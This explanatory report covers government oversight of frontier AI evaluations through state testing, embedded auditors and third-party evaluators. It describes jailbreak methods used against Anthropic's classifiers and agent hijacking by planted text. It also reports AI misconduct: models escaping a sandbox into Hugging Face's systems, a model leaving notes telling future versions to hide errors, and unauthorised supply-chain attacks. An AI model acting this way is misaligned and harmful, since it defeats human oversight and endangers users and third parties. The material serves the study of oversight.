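# How governments can oversee AI model evaluations: testing models themselves, placing auditors inside companies, or relying on outside evaluators

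## What is being overseen, and the three options

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and publish some of the results, usually in a document called a system card. Governments and developers rely partly on such tests in decisions about a model's release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI risks. A government therefore has to decide how far to trust tests it did not run. It can test the models with its own staff, put auditors inside the companies, or rely on private evaluators and on shared facilities where outsiders can test.

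### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Typically, researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes more elaborate methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff may give a model software tools and a computer task, bring in specialists to probe it, or compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

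Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, distinguished whether a model has a dangerous ability from whether it is inclined to use that ability harmfully. Capability tests measure the ability. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI ran the tests reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, including a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to a summary of AISI's work on the blog AppSec Adventures (2026).

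A behaviour test examines what a model is inclined to do. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (the outside components that other programs depend on) without authorisation. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

In a safeguard test, evaluators attack the protections a developer has put around a model, mainly its training to refuse harmful requests and the filters on its inputs and outputs. Researchers have got past refusal training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

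Safeguards make ability harder to measure. When a model refuses a dangerous question, testers can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is unable to answer or merely trained not to. To measure ability, they therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse. Even then, it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings of the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR. AISI thought the science was too new for an independent evaluation to certify any system as safe.

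An audit covers more than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. An audit may include model evaluations and what the paper calls verification, which is the checking of one particular claim, such as the amount of computation used in a training run.

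If a company says it monitors the AI agents working on its own code, an auditor can check this only by examining the monitoring system and the logs and talking to staff. Questioning the model can't show whether the monitor works, who reads its alerts or what they do about them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out this kind of audit at Anthropic in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found a single setting change that made the company's software misclassify agents' traffic, so that monitoring of that traffic became much less likely. Auditors can also examine the design of training runs, decisions about who may use a model, and the company's own security, according to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*.

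### Where in a model's life a check can fall

Development begins with collecting and cleaning data. There is no model to test yet, but an auditor can examine the data and the training plan, and the developer can test earlier or smaller models for warning signs, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed. Pre-training comes next and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Along the way, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. A tester with access to them can repeat the same evaluation at intervals and see an ability appear while there is still time to pause the run. In post-training, the developer shapes the raw model for use, alternating between further training and tests.

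A test result applies only to the version tested. About a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, AISI tried a newer checkpoint on the same simulated network attack. The checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and it completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Before releasing a model, or sometimes instead of releasing it, a developer uses it in its own research and operations, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this stage is riskier than it sounds and hard for regulators to observe. Companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Regulators can learn about released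 products from user reports, press coverage and outside research, but they have no such sources for internal models, so they cannot independently find out which ones exist or how the company uses them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of these models. That would help, but regulators would still be relying on the company's own account.

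In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped from their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check just before release would have come too late. The checks that suit models while they are still internal are mostly audits of how a company monitors its agents and what permissions those agents have, along with tests of the models themselves.

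Most outside evaluation has instead taken place shortly before release, with the evaluator testing a checkpoint through an application programming interface (API), which lets the evaluator's software send requests to the model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. After release, anyone can test the public product. AISI suggests new tests whenever a developer makes a significant update or connects new tools, or when outside researchers discover a new way to draw out the model's abilities.

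### How much of the model the tester can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels.

- **Black-box access** lets the tester send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. It can still be generous. A developer may include earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version or the model's written reasoning, and may switch off the filters.
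- **Grey-box access** opens some of the internals. The tester may see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, or part of the activity inside the network, and may be able to train the model further on chosen data.
- **White-box access** opens the full internals, including the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network and that training has adjusted. The tester can inspect and alter the model's internal states and retrain it towards an objective of the tester's own.

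Deeper access to a model allows stronger tests, and some methods that work on a model's internals have exposed dangerous abilities that questioning alone missed. But deeper access also gives a careless or dishonest tester more to leak. A developer can reduce some of this risk by offering many grey-box and some white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

Depth of access is only one of a tester's needs. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors treat information about the model and time for the work as separate needs, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add the number of queries and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one received. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to internals for estimating how differently a model treats two groups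 of people, but that access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The access an assessor should have therefore depends on what the assessor is looking for.

### Why a developer's own results are not enough

Shevlane and colleagues argued that nothing can substitute for internal testing, because a developer's own researchers understand the model's design and have deeper access to it than an API gives. There is still a reason for someone else to check the developer's work, even if the developer is honest.

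The case for government oversight rests partly on a conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Staff who work closely together can also talk each other out of their doubts.

The harm from a mistake falls largely on people other than the developer. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, may never have dealt with the developer. Economists call such harm an externality, and a firm that does not bear it has less reason to spend money preventing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that competition weakens this incentive further, since a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one that does not.

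Much of the evidence about a model never becomes public. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how the model did on internal tests. They have good reason to withhold some of this, because it may be a trade secret or show an attacker how to defeat a safeguard. Brundage and his co-authors therefore conclude that independent experts should examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Companies can also lack information that state testers have, such as national-security knowledge about threats, and AISI counts access to this knowledge among the advantages of testing by public bodies.

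### Who employs the assessor, and where the assessor works

The three options differ in who employs the assessor and where the assessor works. In direct government testing, the assessors are public employees who usually work from outside the company. AISI does this in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does it in the United States. Third-party evaluators are independent of both the developer and the government, and have also tended to work from outside. Some laws now give them a formal role. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. An embedded auditor, whoever employs them, works inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's.

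| Option | Employer | Usual place of work | Access | Expertise | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct government testing | The state | Outside the developer | Mainly to the model; the state can add secret information about threats | AI testing and national security | Public budget |
| Embedded auditors | The state or a private body | The developer's offices | Internal systems, staff and documents, often the model too | AI research and the inspection of organisations | Public money, the developer, or the evaluator's own funds |
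| Third-party evaluators and testbeds | A company or non-profit | Their own premises or a shared facility | From the public product to some internals | Specialists in fields such as biology or hacking | Fees, donations or public support |

Other industries have embedded civil servants. Kwon and Casper point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work on site at nuclear facilities and see monitoring data in real time. The AI industry has begun with private staff. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that evaluators led by a specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's evaluators are both third-party evaluators and embedded auditors, so a government that relied on them would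 be combining two of the three options.

Evaluators employed outside an AI company may be funded by that company or by their own organization. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, while METR would use its own money for any part it took in the embedded evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Working inside a company's offices also does not guarantee access to the model. Goyal and colleagues note that investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in but could not query the main model involved. An outside evaluator with a well-designed interface might have been able to examine it more fully.

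A testbed is a shared, controlled computing environment meant to give outsiders that kind of view. It lets a tester evaluate a model while the developer's weights and the tester's questions both stay private. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, which builds software for such arrangements, with Anthropic and AISI. The secure computation took little more than a minute, but the partners replaced the frontier model with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and used five rows of a biology dataset instead of a confidential biosecurity test.

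## The case for direct government testing

Supporters of direct government testing argue that governments have knowledge that companies lack. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know in detail how such weapons work, and people who know this are not free to share it with an AI company. Supporters also point out that public testers answer to elected politicians, take no fee from the companies they test, and can run the same tests on every company's models.

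### What a government brings to a test

Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, because a private company would struggle to assess such a secret risk alone. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, playing the attacker and trying to draw out dangerous information. They then compiled a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy or medicine, and kept it at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. In a preliminary test on hundreds of invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms.

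Real conversations were harder to classify. When news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some of their conversations, and Anthropic needed a further step that reviews flagged conversations as a group to clear them. Still, neither side could have built the tool alone, because Anthropic lacked the knowledge behind the list and could not share its users' conversations with the NNSA.

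According to AISI, working out how an AI system could lead to a disaster often takes highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might follow them. This is true for both biology and hacking. In the United States, that information is scattered across the government, so CAISI's predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. Its founding members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government systems, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, an announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses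 CAISI. Members lend experts and equipment and carry out joint red-teaming and risk assessments. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

Independence matters as much for the choice of tests as for their honesty, because a developer can make a model look good without falsifying anything, just by choosing what to measure. CAISI's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gives an idea of how much this matters. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that on CAISI's tests the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

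CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five fields, which it chose before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure that its set-up was not lowering the model's performance. On well-known mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 came close to the best American models. It fell further behind on tests that it could not have seen. In one of these, PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, models have to rewrite software tools in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

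To put all the models on one scale, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the record of successes and failures, giving each field equal weight. Each additional 200 points on the scale triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4.

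DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the model on cloud computers without the company's cooperation. An auditor who works only for paying developers would have had no client. CAISI does have a non-financial interest of its own, since its tasks include tracking competition between the United States and China, according to slides from March (NIST, 2026). Fixing the tests in advance gives some protection against a biased selection, and CAISI has reported results in DeepSeek's favour. V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had put DeepSeek behind on cost.

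An old argument for state testing of dangerous products is that government testers are accountable to the public. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) draws a comparison with cars. Researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash vehicles into walls with dummies inside, share the data with the public and set national standards. If a public tester falls short, legislators can demand an explanation, as Congress did in August 2026 after CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations.

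A government that tests a model also learns early what it will have to defend against. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that AI companies often know what their models can do weeks or months before the hospitals, small firms and town halls that would suffer from an attack do. They propose that CAISI test models with new abilities two or three weeks before general release and pass any alarming result to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. If CISA's director judged that a serious incident was imminent, the agency could draw on an existing fund to help likely victims find and fix security weaknesses. A private evaluator could give the same warning but has no such fund or legal powers.

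### One test, from agreement to repair

CAISI and AISI's work on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers shows how a government test works. These classifiers are filters meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The work depended on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. As NIST summarises CAISI's memoranda, the two sides share results confidentially and the developer waives its terms of service. Without the waiver, a government tester who tried to jailbreak a model would break the developer's rules.

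CAISI has since renegotiated the early agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Next, the developer supplies the models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of versions, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model, then refine it against progressively stronger defences. Helpful-only versions let them measure how harmful the answers were. Anthropic also gave the testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on forbidden requests, and let them see the classifiers' scores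 as they worked. An attacker who can see the scores can tell whether a new wording has come closer to getting past the classifiers, even when they still block it.

Governments need to protect material this sensitive. The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, where staff with security clearance can use secret information about threats. AISI divides its staff into groups that see only what their work requires, and gives each major company and each pre-release test a code name. It also pays for regular attempts to break into its own systems.

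During the test, the government teams found several ways past the classifiers. They could get a harmful exchange through by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They disguised requests with ciphers and swapped characters, and split harmful text into fragments that looked innocent in a longer passage. They also built a program that automatically improved an attack, turning a weak jailbreak into a universal one that works across many kinds of harmful request.

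The testers reported to Anthropic as they went, with daily contact in the busiest periods, and continued after the models were on sale. Anthropic patched the false-review trick. Another attack, a universal jailbreak, encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic responded by rebuilding the architecture of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also reports that the work led to concrete improvements. But neither account gives the attacks' success rates before and after the repairs, and both come from participants in the work. They are good evidence that government testers found real vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence of how many remained.

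### Three published evaluations

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's July 2025 examination of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. The CAISI team had early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, and then attacked the released product. It found two new security flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team got around those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which text planted where the agent will read it gives the agent false instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

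The attack required people who understood both ordinary software security and the odd weaknesses of language models. A team with only one of these skills might have judged the two flaws harmless.

AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse ran from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of its safeguards, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that the testers could attack the others one at a time. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its rules. It also retrained parts of its filters and closed gaps that let harmful material enter or leave without passing through any filter.

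By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to beat the full system, and developing an attack triggered many warnings. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before succeeding, but OpenAI had exempted AISI from bans. Exempting testers is the right way to look for weaknesses, but it made AISI's task much easier than a criminal's would be, so the results are a poor estimate of how often criminals will succeed.

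AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 measured what the model could do, so it gave Anthropic nothing to fix. Anthropic had already decided against a general release because of the model's hacking skill, and some people had dismissed that decision as publicity. Ball and Frazier cite AISI's result as outside confirmation that the concern about hacking was genuine.

AISI also set capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level challenge. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level. On the simulated 32-step network attack, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising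 at that limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better. But no one was defending the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but would not say whether it could beat a well-defended one.

Because AISI owns the simulation, it can test other companies' models on it too. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the result of the first version of Mythos Preview.

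### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

The agreements with CAISI leave much to each company and each test. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a more formal procedure for one kind of risk, hacking. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA (for the Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War) and CISA (for Homeland Security) develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.
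2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department.
3. A developer that wishes to take part asks the government whether a model under development meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
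5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also says these provisions must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Commerce, through NIST, is only one of the departments that the others must consult, though CAISI has a role in the resulting framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. (By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The White House finalised the framework by early August, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

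An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump adviser who lobbied against that draft, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. He also understood the order to cover only models with a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not small updates, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

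With that limit, the government could miss a notable jump in ability because the update looked small. In AISI's tests, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulation that the earlier one had failed, and AISI concluded that such jumps do not always come with a new model. The government would have to run at least a quick test on each update to know which ones were small.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the danger. The order also provided no new money.

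Compulsory testing would close the first of these gaps, but Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could impose it under existing law. The most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry towards the needs of national defence and collect information from firms. They think none of its powers neatly covers an order to hand over a model. Their own plan is voluntary, and they admit that its biggest uncertainty is whether companies would agree to it, but they see reasons for companies to do so. A company that skipped the test and then saw its model used in a wave of attacks would face public anger, and voluntary testing might prevent compulsory rules.

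### Who checks the NSA?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outsider with the technical knowledge to catch a mistake takes part. If the benchmark measures the wrong skills, or the threshold is too high, a dangerous model could pass without anyone outside a small group of officials knowing why. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can't examine the full reasoning either.

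Liu takes the NSA director to decide both the threshold and whether a given model meets it. The order explicitly gives the director only the first decision, and says that a developer may ask "the Federal Government" about the second. The framework might clarify who makes that second decision, but the White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

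There are several replies to Liu's objection. The NSA knows more than almost anyone about how skilled attackers break into computers, and Senator Mark Warner, a critic of the administration's record on AI, praised the decision to put the agency in charge of classified testing, CyberScoop reports. Secrecy is also useful because models learn the answers to widely distributed tests, as Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, so a government needs questions that no model has seen. Scale and CAISI had just built such a test together, with 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Finally, the director must consult other officials, the agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, and a designation leads only to a request for access.

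These replies justify keeping the test secret, but not the lack of an outside check on it. People with security clearance who work outside the NSA could review the benchmark without making its questions public. Liu proposes this, with federally funded research centres as assessors and cleared agencies still making the final decision. Consultation is a weaker safeguard because the officials the director consults all serve the same administration, and the director does not need their agreement.

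A government tester answers to voters only through politicians, who may have their own reasons to want a particular result. Warner said he would watch for attempts to use testing to push companies into changes that suit the president's political aims. In October 2026, the White House was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials, according to CNA. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring CAISI more influence and money.

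### How AISI works, and where it differs

AISI described its methods in an early account, written before it changed its name in February 2025. AISI starts by describing how a particular person could use an AI system to cause a particular harm, then designs a test to fit that person. If the worry is about a beginner, the prompts should sound like a beginner's, and AISI may take them from recordings of real novices using a chatbot. It eventually aims to decide in advance which results would cross a danger threshold.

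Testing has three tiers, and a worrying result in one triggers the next. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a significant rise in a dangerous ability, specialists spend another one to two weeks drawing out the model's best performance by hand and trying new attacks. For the most serious cases, AISI plans full expert red-teaming and sometimes experiments that compare people working with and without the model. This can take several more weeks.

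A test that went through all three tiers could easily take longer than the 30 days in the US order. To save time, AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but nobody yet knows how similar the models have to be for the results to carry over.

AISI also tries to save time by doing as much as possible before the model arrives. Staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and senior researchers review them. This works like preregistration in medicine, where researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, and it makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming measure afterwards. AISI also keeps the tasks it uses to improve its prompts separate from the scoring tasks, because tuning prompts on the scoring tasks would overstate what the model can do.

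CAISI and AISI share many methods and have tested the same systems together, but they have different missions. AISI's mission is to inform governments about how safe frontier AI is. It has tested whether models can manipulate people's beliefs, act for long periods without human control, or be used in attacks. CAISI's tasks, according to NIST, include helping American AI spread at home and abroad. A body that promotes an industry may find it awkward to publish bad news about it, though CAISI has shown no sign of reluctance in its private reports to OpenAI and Anthropic.

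The two bodies also get their expertise in different ways. AISI built a large team of its own and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget and relies more on outside help, borrowing specialists through TRAINS and using private tests from organisations such as METR and SecureBio. It has focused much of its own work on AI agents. In one project, it built an imitation of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of generated files and measured how easily planted text could hijack an agent working in it. It also has a program that evolves attacks over many rounds and records how much effort it takes to break each model. A fixed list of attacks makes models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt.

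### Access, skills and facilities

To measure what a model can do at its worst, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers for a helpful-only version alongside the one they intend to release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further on chosen examples. This is generous black-box access with some grey-box tools, and it does not require the model's weights. Testers also need to talk regularly with the developer's own evaluators and see their results, or they may waste days rediscovering how to get the model to perform well. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI says that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI depended on unreleased tools and details of their safeguards. The companies provided all of this voluntarily, and a less willing company could provide less.

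Testing models takes a range of skills that one person rarely has. A team needs machine-learning researchers who can draw out a model's full capabilities, and specialists in biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons or hacking who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds plausible. Some of them need security clearance. The team also needs software engineers, because the quality of an automated test depends on the environment it runs in and the program that grades it. AISI uses language models to grade long answers, and first checks their grades against those of human experts.

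A government needs computers powerful enough to run open-weight models, simulated networks for hacking tests, and rooms and systems approved for secret work. It has to guard these facilities well. The Congressional Research Service warns that a store of model details and information about threats would attract attackers. Agents under test can also escape, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for responding to such incidents, based partly on CAISI's experience of secure testing. They include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

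Government testers also need protection from the developer. If they run a secret test on a model hosted on the company's servers, the company could record the questions. AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. It also wants to agree with developers on how much of its method it must reveal for them to trust its results and fix the problems it finds.

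## The case for auditors inside the companies

When a government tests a model from outside, the company decides what to hand over. The testers may learn a lot about the model, but they can't see how the company trained it or how its own staff are using it. Supporters of embedded auditors argue that serious risks now arise during training and internal use, and that an assessor has to be inside the company to examine them properly.

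### What an auditor can see from inside

Some worrying behaviour appears during training and may be invisible by the time training ends. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026). OpenAI published this finding itself. Charnock and colleagues explain how a test of the finished model could miss such behaviour. Partway through training, a model may write openly in its reasoning about pursuing an aim its developer did not intend. Later it may still pursue the aim but stop mentioning it, or describe it in innocent terms. An auditor who can compare checkpoints and read the training records might notice the change.

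Training can also go wrong by accident. Anthropic reported that in 8% of a model's training episodes, a technical error caused the company to reward the model partly for what it wrote in its private reasoning. Such rewards can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes monitoring that reasoning less reliable. The evidence of this error was in the training set-up, which outside testers do not normally see.

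Once a company starts using a model internally, outsiders have to rely on the company's figures, which can be accurate but misleading. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. But the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor with access to the system could have asked what traffic OpenAI counted in the total. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such tests when they involve sufficiently capable models.

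Internal systems also change constantly as developers give their agents new tools, assign them new kinds of work and alter the monitoring. A copy made for outside testers soon goes out of date, and the testers can't easily check that it was accurate to begin with.

Auditors on site can also ask follow-up questions more easily. During the Hugging Face investigation, the assessors asked OpenAI how it had put together the data they were reading, and then asked for a fuller set of transcripts. Outsiders can make these requests, but each one may need a new negotiation if the material is sensitive. An auditor in the office can talk to the engineer who built a monitor, look at the alerts it produced that week, and go back to the engineer if the alerts don't match the engineer's account. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI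 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Giving auditors access on site can also be safer than giving them remote access. A remote tester needs passwords or keys that work over the internet, and an attacker who steals them may get the same access. On site, the company can require auditors to use its own computers in a secure room. For the most sensitive material, this may be the only access a company would accept.

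Auditors already in place can also start work sooner after an accident, because they know the systems and the lawyers have agreed on the terms.

### Resident inspectors in nuclear power and banking

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. A federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, requires the plant's operator to give them an office and the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have, as long as they follow the rules on security and radiation. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

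On an ordinary day, a resident inspector might visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch a repair or a safety test and sit in on a planning meeting. When something goes wrong, the inspector is often the first government official to look into it. Resident inspectors report to an NRC regional office, and the NRC can order a plant to correct a problem or shut down.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the part of the Treasury that supervises national banks, also keeps permanent examiners at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, these examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and they report to the Comptroller. They read the bank's internal risk reports, check samples of its loans and meet the managers responsible for them.

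An on-site office would be much less useful without these legal powers. The inspectors can ask for information without the company's permission, watch the same company long enough to learn what is normal there, and report to an agency that can act on what they find. A government could supervise AI companies the same way, with a permanent team of public employees assigned to each one. Part of the team could work remotely if it kept the same rights to information. Charnock and colleagues cite several papers that propose that AI oversight borrow from industries with on-site review, including one by Werbach and Conti-Brown (2026), who use bank supervision as a model.

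The comparison with nuclear inspection has limits, because AI inspectors would have few settled standards to apply, while nuclear inspectors can check a plant against a detailed licence and decades of engineering standards. AI systems also change much faster than reactors do. These differences make a continuous presence more useful, but they also mean that inspectors would have to rely more on their own judgement, and two good inspectors might disagree about whether a company's monitoring was adequate.

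### Should the auditors be public employees?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants permanent oversight of AI companies but thinks private evaluators should do it. In September 2026 he argued that oversight should focus on the company, because dangers can come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. Under his proposal, a few evaluators from an outside organisation would read the company's internal messages and logs, talk to its executives and be able to contact the government directly.

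Leicht argues against sending civil servants. He thinks the US government lacks enough people with the right skills, while organisations such as METR already have them and can hire faster. Several departments are also competing for control of AI policy, and a team of inspectors built by one department might lose its role if that department lost. Private evaluators could work for whichever department won. They also know the companies' staff and culture. He suspects that an internal chat channel would go quiet if a team from the National Security Agency joined it.

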